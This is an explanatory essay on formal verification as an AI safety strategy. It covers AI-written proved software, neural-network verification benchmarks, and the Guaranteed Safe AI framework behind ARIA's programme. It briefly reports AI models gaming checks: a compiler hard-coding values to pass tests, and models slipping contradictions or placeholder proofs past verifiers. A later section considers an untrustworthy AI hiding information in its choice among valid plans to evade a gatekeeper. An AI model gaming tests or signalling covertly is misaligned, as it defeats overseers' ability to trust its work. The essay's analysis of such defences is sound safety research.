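# AI-written verified software as a safety strategy: a substitute for verifying AI, or a lesser goal?

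## What can be proved: an AI system, its output, or a program it writes?

AI-written verified software is ordinary software that a language model produces together with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. A separate program checks the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying technique, formal verification, back to Alan Turing. Few engineers use it, because proving a program correct takes far more human labour than writing it, but language models have begun to take over that labour. Some AI safety researchers and funders who had hoped to prove that AI systems themselves are safe now focus on verified software. For example, ARIA, which funds research for the British government, set aside £20 million in its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (2026) for teams that use AI to build security-critical software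 with machine-checked proofs, and for a team that tries to break the results.

How much this does for the safety of AI depends on what, exactly, the proof is about.

### Specification, implementation and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every allowed input. The property, written in a formal language, is called the specification, and the program that runs is called the implementation. The proof starts from the program's text and some stated assumptions and derives the specification in steps small enough for a machine to follow. A program called the proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

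*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the small example of a routine that takes a list of numbers in ascending order and a target number, and returns the position where the target belongs. The specification requires every number before that position to be smaller than the target and every number from that position on to be at least as large as the target. It leaves open how the routine finds the position, so an implementation may check the list item by item or repeatedly halve it. The specification covers only lists in ascending order, so the proof guarantees nothing about the result for an unsorted list.

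Most software has not been proved correct. Its makers test it by running it on a selection of inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Bursuc and colleagues point out that testing can typically show that bugs are present but not that they are absent, since there are too many possible inputs to try. They cite Shellshock, a security hole in a standard component of Unix systems that went undiscovered for 25 years. In his essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, says that testing provides confidence while proof provides a guarantee. He still wants to keep tests, which find many errors quickly and cheaply.

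The guarantee holds only if everything in the trusted base is correct. The trusted base includes the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, the runtime, the hardware and the proof's assumptions. A flawless program can still misbehave if the compiler mistranslates it.

Three tools are common in this field. Dafny is a programming language with built-in support for specifications and a verifier that checks programs against them without running the code. Verus provides similar verification for programs in Rust, a language used for operating systems and other low-level software. Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so programs and proofs about them can be written together. Vericoding means having a language model produce an implementation and its proof from a formal specification, whereas "vibe coding" starts from a loose description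 in English.

### One tank, three things to verify

One example is a controller for a water tank that holds 100 cubic metres and must never overflow. Once per cycle, a sensor measures the level (given here in cubic metres), and the controller opens the inflow valve or keeps it shut. An open valve adds at most 2 cubic metres per cycle. Customers draw water off, which only lowers the level.

One reason to let an AI manage this tank is that a trained neural network might learn to fill it at night, when electricity is cheap, or ahead of a hot day. The question is whether to prove something about the network, its output, or a program it writes.

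The proof could be about the network itself. After training, the network is a fixed mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the measured level, the hour and the forecast temperature, and returns a command to the valve. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to show that for a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a set P of unsafe outputs, f(x) lies outside P for every x in X. For the tank, X would contain every combination of hour, forecast and measured level in which the level is above 98, and P would contain the command "open". This proof covers only a single decision. "The tank never overflows" is a claim about the network and the tank running in a loop, where each command alters the next measurement, so proving it also requires analyzing all the states the loop can reach. Retraining the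 network produces a different function, which needs a new proof.

Another option is to leave the network unexamined and check each command before it takes effect. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed a filter that does this, called a shield, and tested it on a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank's valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open, and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The specification requires the level to stay below 100 litres. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93. This approach is attractive because computing the shield requires the specification and a rough model of the tank, but no knowledge of the network's inner workings. The shield has to stay in place after training ends because the network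 may continue to propose unsafe commands. A stricter filter, called a gatekeeper, lets an output take effect only if it comes with an accepted proof of safety.

The remaining option removes the network from the tank's controls. A language model writes a short conventional program for the valve, together with a proof. Once the checker accepts the proof, an engineer installs the program, which then runs without the language model. Whatever flaws the model has, it cannot open the valve. However, the program will fill the tank at night only if someone has specified a rule for doing so.

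### The proof for the tank program

Suppose the program opens the valve only if the measured level is at most 98. The specification is that the true level never exceeds 100. The proof needs four assumptions: the level starts at 100 or below, the measured level equals the true level, an open valve adds at most 2 per cycle, and a closed valve adds nothing.

The proof uses induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that each cycle preserves it. It holds at the start by assumption. Suppose the level is at most 100 at the beginning of some cycle. If it is at most 98, the program may open the valve, and the level ends at no more than 98 + 2 = 100. If it is above 98, the valve stays shut, and the level ends no higher than it began. The level is still at most 100 in both cases, so it is at most 100 after every cycle.

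Testing can miss an error that any attempt at the proof would expose. Suppose a programmer rounds the measurement to the nearest whole number before comparing it with 98. Tests at every whole-number level from 0 to 100 find nothing wrong. But at 98.4 the program rounds down to 98 and opens the valve, and the level can reach 100.4. The induction step of the proof fails here because a rounded value of 98 does not establish that the level is at most 98.

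A statement that carries an induction of this kind is an inductive invariant. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, define it by three conditions: it follows from the starting assumptions, it stays true through one pass of the system, and it implies the safety property. For the tank, the safety property happens to be its own invariant. But suppose the valve, once open, must stay open for three cycles, as in the hot-water example. The program must now refuse to open it above 94, and "the level is at most 100" no longer always stays true through a pass, because a tank at 100 with two compulsory cycles still to run would go to 104. The program never lets the tank get into that state, but the proof has to show this. To do so, someone has to find a stronger invariant: the level plus twice the number of compulsory cycles remaining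 is at most 100.

The specification also needs checking, because a program that never opens the valve satisfies it but leaves the customers without water. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore required that their tank never overflow and never run dry.

If the simple program's sensor reads 1 too low, it shows 98 when the true level is 99. The program then opens the valve, the level reaches 101, and the water overflows. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the measured and true levels agree is false. Moving the proof to a network or a shield that relies on the same sensor would not prevent the overflow.

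One remedy is to include the error in the model. If the sensor may read up to 1 too low, a threshold of 97 restores the guarantee, since a reading of 97 then means a true level of at most 98. Mitsch and Platzer take this approach and prove safety for errors within a stated bound, though that bound is one more assumption. They also derive monitors that compare measurements with the model while the system runs and switch to a fallback controller when the two disagree. However, a simple comparison of successive readings can miss a constant error. Readings of 98 and then 100 fit a rise of 2 exactly, even if the true levels were 99 and 101.

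A reservoir in Missouri failed in this way in December 2005, although nobody had formally proved anything about its controls. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the accident for the American energy regulator in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*. Pumps filled the hilltop reservoir, and the controls were set to stop the last pump at an indicated height of 1,594 feet. The lowest point of the wall was at about 1,597 feet. On the morning of the accident, an operator stopped the last pump at an indicated 1,593.7 feet, just within the limit. The true level was about 4 feet higher because the pipe that housed the sensors was not firmly anchored and had shifted. Water overflowed the wall, the embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. Staff had noticed the problem in October and lowered the limit by 2 feet to allow for it, but the day before the breach, a separate gauge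 in the power plant read 4.2 feet above the sensors. An emergency probe was also installed too high, at 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest point of the wall.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

We can rely on a proof from a language model, even though nobody would rely on the model's word, because checking a proof is a very different task from finding one. Finding the stronger invariant for the tank requires seeing that the compulsory cycles matter and working out the right way to count them, while checking it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The gap is enormous in real software. ARIA puts the effort of verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, at about 27 person-years.

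A proof checker mechanically tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and it rejects the proof if any step does not. The source of the proof does not matter, even if it is a model that someone has tampered with. As ARIA puts it, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". In Lean, the part that has to be right is the kernel, a core of a few thousand lines. De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that this is small enough for people to audit completely, and independent versions of the kernel in other languages serve as a cross-check.

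Tests offer much weaker protection than proofs against an untrustworthy author, who can fit the program to the tests. De Moura reports that a C compiler, which AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks, hard-codes values to pass its test suite. A program that works only on the tested inputs could not be proved correct for all inputs.

Models can still cheat in other ways. Zhao and colleagues caught models writing a contradiction into a program as an assumption, which makes any statement provable, or using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Software can easily detect both, and Bursuc and colleagues scan every submission for such patterns as well as running the proof checker. It is harder to ensure that the specification does not come unexamined from the same untrusted source. A model free to choose what it proves could prove that the tank never exceeds 1,000 cubic metres, and the checker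 would accept the proof. Zhao and colleagues therefore want human oversight to shift from the details of the code to the specification.

In principle, the same asymmetry applies to proofs about neural networks, since a machine could check such a proof if someone found one. But anyone verifying a finished network must take its weights as training left them, while a program can be rewritten to make the proof easier. In experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, the model was free to rewrite the implementation in this way over several attempts.

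So the program is easier to verify than the network, and using it takes the AI out of the tank's control loop. But the proof covers only the control of the valve. It doesn't show what the language model will do with its next task, or whether anyone could write a specification for the things people most want AI systems to do, such as forecasting demand on a hot day or advising the engineer. What do we gain and lose by moving the proof from the network to a program the network writes?

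## How far can properties of a neural network be proved?

In neural-network verification, the proof is about the trained network itself, and the standard property is local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust at an image x if it assigns the same class to x and to every image within a small distance ε of x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition covers every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

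With an ε of 1/255, each number may change by up to one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Even this small range is too large to test exhaustively. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, the image has more than 10^1,400 variants.

Verifiers have to prove robustness locally, around chosen inputs, because a useful network must change its decision somewhere. The water tank controller, for instance, has to switch from "open" to "shut" at some level, and near that level a small change in the reading changes the command.

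### Bounds and cases

A network computes its output in layers of simple units. In many networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Bound propagation applies these steps to a whole range of inputs at once and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's output.

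Suppose a network has one input x, two units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h1 + h2. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

The true range is 0 to 1, since y is the absolute value of x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores that both depend on the same x. Its bounds always contain the true range, but they can be too loose to be useful. Here, interval arithmetic cannot prove that y stays below 1.5, although it does. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of such severe over-approximations but adds that methods of this type work well in practice.

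Splitting the allowed inputs into two cases at x = 0 recovers the true bound. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit returns x and the second returns zero, so y = x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit returns zero and the second returns −x, so y = −x. In both cases, y lies between 0 and 1.

The same trick works for any network of ReLU units. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once we fix the mode of every unit, the output is a linear formula in the inputs, and its range is easy to compute. But n units have 2^n combinations of modes, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

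Nobody expects a method that avoids this explosion for every network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester builds networks that encode logical formulas with true-or-false variables. Each network can produce a certain output only if some choice of values makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly tell whether any such formula can be made true, and no known method can do that quickly for every formula.

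Most networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound, a selective kind of case splitting. If the bounds show that the input to a unit stays between 2 and 5, the unit is always on and needs no split. When ε is small, this is true of many units.

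The tools also use better bounds than intervals. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the same reason, h2 ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, the true upper bound, without any splitting. A lower bound needs lines below the graph, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. A slope of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2 gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, x cancels and y ≥ 0. The winning tool of 2026, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically by gradient ascent, a method related to the one used to train networks.

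If the bounds still don't prove the property, the tool splits one unit into its on and off cases and recomputes the bounds for each. When the bounds prove the property for a case, the tool skips all the combinations of other units' states within it. It splits only the remaining cases further.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

For years, researchers tested their tools on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds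 to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the competition allowed under two minutes per problem, and three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (specific inputs for which a network violates the property). One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs.

The competition has grown along with the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, and eleven entered in 2026. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This figure is somewhat flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny networks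 of about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the rate is 91%. The results of Ladner and colleagues vary widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
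| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Robustness | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness, from one changed pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Some of those properties let only one pixel change, which presumably leaves most units fixed in one mode. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and straight lines fit these less well. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. But they also removed every problem that a simple method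 could solve, so the score of 123 out of 200 is for hard cases.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. No other tool reported nearly as many, and false claims are hard to detect on this problem set because its designers had also removed nearly every case with a counterexample. Elsewhere in the competition, the organizers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect, compared with 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

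These errors reflect a difference from the proof checkers of the previous section. A Lean proof can come from anyone because a small kernel checks it. The competition requires a concrete input from any tool that reports a violation, but it accepts the verdict "proved" without a proof, so the whole verifier has to be trusted. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be especially welcome for the runner-up, vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but this is a test result, and formal verification is supposed to give more assurance than testing. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

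Certified training makes networks easier to verify by rewarding tight bounds during training. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train image classifiers for the 2026 competition. With ε at 2/255, one of them classifies 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% are both correct and robust. With ε at 8/255, the figures for the same design fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A stronger guarantee therefore requires giving up a good deal of accuracy. In theory, every network has a near-copy that simple interval bounds can verify, but according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, constructing it is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

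### Language models

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that GPT-2 would still choose the same next token if these numbers varied slightly. They used the version with 124 million parameters and know of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. When they considered only the 20 most likely tokens, they certified the choice for 45 of 50 samples. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they certified it for 20 of 50.

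The guarantee allows variation of only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified set contains no text except the original. The result is also not a proof in the strict sense, because it relies on an error term estimated from samples. Zhang and colleagues used this term to cover the part of the network's behaviour that their formulas leave out, and doubled it for safety. They describe their results as sound and found no counterexample in 450 attempts across two models, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case.

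The experiments also show how quickly verification time can rise with model size. One test checked whether an attention head, a component that determines which tokens the model draws on, keeps favouring the same token. In the second layer of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, this took about 22 seconds per sample and succeeded 48% of the time. On the 355-million-parameter version, it took about 2,700 seconds and succeeded 41% of the time, even though the permitted variation was half as large. Verification of whole language models has only just reached the small version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

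Proofs might become shorter if they used knowledge of how a network works inside. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 one-layer transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2^47 operations and establishes an average accuracy of 99.9%.

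Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism in the networks. A network gives roughly 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The proof can therefore consider only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about everything else. This version needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees an accuracy of 95%. Proofs that rely on more of the mechanism need about 2^21 operations, but the best of these guarantees only 70%.

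The missing accuracy comes from parts of the network that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume that these parts do as much damage as possible, and the assumed damage multiplies across several components until the bound is uninformative, even if the real disturbance is tiny. This is discouraging for large models, which have many more components and much less complete explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

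A weaker aim is to bound how often a model fails, but even rare failures matter at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query models billions of times a day, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion happens daily. Naive sampling is a poor way to detect such a failure. If n random samples contain no failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion takes three billion samples. For this reason, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 as too small to estimate by naive sampling.

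*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers. The method alters the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers more often, then samples answers from the copy. To correct for the higher rate, it weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that is 10,000 times as likely from the copy therefore counts as 1/10,000. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 10^−4, whereas 500 samples from the original would usually contain no harmful answers.

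However, this is an estimate for one query at a time, and it gives no assurance about queries that attackers have not yet invented. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees about rare events, but says that adapting the established techniques to language models is an open challenge. All these methods also need a way to decide which answers are harmful.

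### What would the specification be?

Engineers may overcome the obstacle of scale, since the time needed to solve the ACAS Xu problems fell from days to seconds in nine years. But even if a verifier could process the largest language model in a second, somebody would still have to state the property to be proved. For the tank, this meant defining a set X of permitted inputs and a set P of unsafe outputs. For a language model, X is easy to define as every text up to some length, but nobody has written down the set P for "causes no harm" or "does not deceive".

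Whether an answer is harmful depends on more than its text. Advice to take two tablets can help one patient and poison another, so no list of forbidden sentences could separate safe answers from dangerous ones. P would have to refer to the reader, the reader's circumstances and what happens afterwards. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI try to describe these with a mathematical model of the world.

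Deception is also hard to define formally. If a model tells the engineer that an open valve is shut, whether the answer is a lie or a mistake depends on whether the model internally represented the valve as open. A formal definition would have to identify such representations in the network's activations for every topic the model can discuss. Even then, the model's statements could all be true and still mislead the engineer by omitting an important fact.

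One way to get a formal specification is to train a second network to recognise harmful text and let P be whatever it flags. The proof would then establish that the first network never produces anything the second one flags, but it would not rule out harmful text that the second network misses.

Local robustness is popular largely because it avoids this problem. Nobody can write a formula for what a stop sign looks like, but robustness requires only that the network's answer stay the same when the image changes slightly. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is still robust at that image if it makes the same mistake on every slightly changed version. Researchers usually start from images with known labels, so their proofs do establish correct answers for slightly changed versions of those images, but not for new photographs.

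One benchmark in the 2026 competition specifies how a network should classify text. Marco Casadio and colleagues chose two safety questions about chatbots, one of which was whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The researchers took sentences that ask the question, generated paraphrases by computer, and converted each sentence and paraphrase into a point in a 30-dimensional space. For each sentence, they drew the smallest box that contains the points of its paraphrases. The specification requires a small network to classify every point in the box as an instance of the question.

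These are the 1,080 problems about tiny networks mentioned above, and two tools settled all of them, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. So the verification is no longer the hard part. But a box may leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated, and it also contains points that match no sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turned the sentences into points or the chatbot that answers the question.

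### Where the property can be stated

People who verify neural networks can reasonably reply that many safety-critical networks are nothing like chatbots. A controller often receives a handful of measurements and returns a few commands, and engineers already know which values are dangerous. One set of problems in Ladner and colleagues concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid at the lowest cost. The properties limit how far the predictions may violate the grid's physical constraints, which require power to balance at each node and lines, generators and voltages to stay within their ratings. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these 69 problems. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and seven tools settled all 62 problems. Some of these require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs fall within given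 ranges, which is much closer to a real engineering requirement than robustness.

Properties like these concern only a single decision. Proving that a controller is safe when it runs in a loop can be done with a neural certificate, a second network trained to mark out a region of safe states. This region serves as an inductive invariant, like the one for the tank program. It must contain no dangerous state, and no step of the controller may lead out of it. An ordinary network verifier can check both conditions after the controller, the certificate and the equations of the system are combined into one network.

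As with machine-checked proofs, it does not matter how training finds the certificate, as long as the verifier accepts it. Yujie Yang and colleagues contributed certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The certificates' properties must hold for every state within the task's bounds, not just near sample points. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three tools settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. Designers can use the counterexamples to retrain the certificates.

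A related kind of certificate shows that a system settles down. It uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must fall as the system runs. The team behind α,β-CROWN trained a controller and a Lyapunov function for a drone moving in two dimensions. Their tool and vibecheck each resolved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. However, the combined network has only 275 parameters, and the team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small trained network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and whether the drone itself is stable depends on how good the approximation is.

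Casadio and colleagues also suggest using small verified networks to filter what reaches a larger model. Such a filter is limited by its specification, and in their benchmark the specification is weak because a box of points corresponds only loosely to the meaning of a sentence.

The reply largely succeeds for a network that controls the tank's valve. The state consists of the tank's level and perhaps a count of compulsory cycles, the danger is a level above 100, and a certificate could cover every state. The reply does not extend to a language model that advises the tank's engineer, because the state would then have to include the engineer, and a certificate needs a list of the state variables and a model of how they change.

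## Why did a programme for guaranteed safe AI turn to software?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) sets out a general design for AI systems that come with safety guarantees, including systems that act among people. The design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability of a violation.

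The tank program has all of these on a small scale. The proof's four assumptions are its world model, and the proof checker is its verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for much more capable AI in much less orderly surroundings. Their examples range from translating code between programming languages to household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

Without a world model, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, as in local robustness. With one, the proof can be about consequences. ARIA gave an example in the 2024 thesis, or founding plan, of its Safeguarded AI programme. The world model runs twice with the same chance events, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The specification then requires:

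P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 10^−4

The formula is short because it leaves "harm" undefined. Somebody still has to define it in terms of the quantities in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that provably agree with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no guarantee to proofs that a person can read and check. Only the top three verifier levels give strong guarantees, and even the weakest of these requires a formula for how much of the system's behaviour is still untested.

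### Checking actions instead of weights

Most of these proofs concern what an AI system does, not the weights of its network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the network, as long as its output passes the verifier. The gatekeeper handles this check. For example, an AI system that plans the next day's output of a country's power stations would have to submit its plan with a proof that, according to the world model, no power line will overload.

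This avoids the problem of scale that limits neural-network verification. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework and later took charge of ARIA's programme, discusses the problem in her essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She largely agrees with critics that the weights of large models are intractable, but replies that the approach does not seek guarantees about them.

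A gatekeeper still lets the AI choose among plans that meet the specification, and an untrustworthy system could exploit that choice. If 1,024 plans meet it, the choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Ammann proposes requiring a further proof that the submitted solution is the only one. The AI can then either give the right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If this is too strict, designers could instead cap the information the choice can carry. One commenter on her essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks where anyone could prove both soundness and uniqueness.

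Ammann also describes a design in which a simple, conservative controller stands by as a backup. The gatekeeper then has to prove only that, over the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup could restore safety, rather than that it will stay safe forever. If the proof fails, the backup takes over. This makes verification much easier, but it requires a backup that can handle every such state and a world model accurate enough to identify those states.

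### Can anyone write the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that for the most serious threats, nobody can. He compares the framework with the verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing, or even about a short circuit in the lander's computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

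Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear which people the model would have to include, since a chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger.

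One commenter called Dickson's objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating bodies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes that a safety board draw up a list of permitted sequences. The proof would then have to show that the machine makes only sequences on the list. But Dickson's objection does apply to another proposal in the same paper, for an AI agent that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a set bound.

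The proponents' main reply is that a world model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. Ammann calls such a model a sound over-approximation. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it can be true, and it may be enough for the proof. The tank proof used this kind of model for the customers, specifying only that they would never add water, not how much they would use. For people in general, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier prove that the specification holds for each of them.

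Ammann applies the idea to viruses. She would check every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says it is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could instead use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

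A vaguer model allows more possibilities, which makes it harder to prove anything. The tank's customers cannot make it overflow whatever they do, so the proof doesn't depend on their behaviour. But a chatbot's readers can misuse almost any helpful answer. A model that allowed readers to do anything would rule out nearly every answer, while one that allowed only likely behaviour would again require predicting what people do.

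Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, doubts that anyone can find over-approximations that are both sound and informative. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly which threats are plausible and why.

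Ammann concedes part of this. She considers natural language too open for a formal definition of safety, so she does not recommend the approach for chatbots. It suits areas that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also expects AI to help experts write models of more complicated systems, although people should still audit the results.

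Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one, but it does not show that a good enough model exists. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. However, a guarantee needs a model that people can audit and that covers every plan, while a dangerous AI needs only a model good enough for one plan to succeed, which may be hidden in its weights.

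The verifier can also take doubts about the model into account. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, added that the specification may itself allow a small probability of harm. He was replying to Dickson, who took the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero.

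For a tank controller that runs one cycle per minute, with an ε of one in a million, this formula guarantees a 99.9% probability of safety over a day but only 59% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it may continue, while a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. Repeated verification helps over a year only if these checks catch the model's errors.

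### ARIA's original plan

David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, started the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA in 2024. Its budget was £59 million, according to Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. The programme aimed to build a gatekeeper for at least one narrow field and show that AI could work better and more robustly there than existing methods. Candidate fields included balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

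ARIA divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a common doubt. "Scaffolding" would produce a proof checker and a language for world models and specifications, because sceptics said nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. "Machine learning" would show that AI systems with proofs can compete with those without. "Applications" would put such a system into real use, because many people doubted anyone would adopt it.

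The machine-learning area had the most varied work. Its researchers would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, to help experts write world models and specifications, and to search for proofs. They would also retrain a powerful model into a network that is easy to verify. ARIA therefore planned some proofs about networks it had trained for that purpose, although the framework mostly avoids proofs about networks. Human auditors would review every change to the world model and the specification, and the proof checker would be formally verified.

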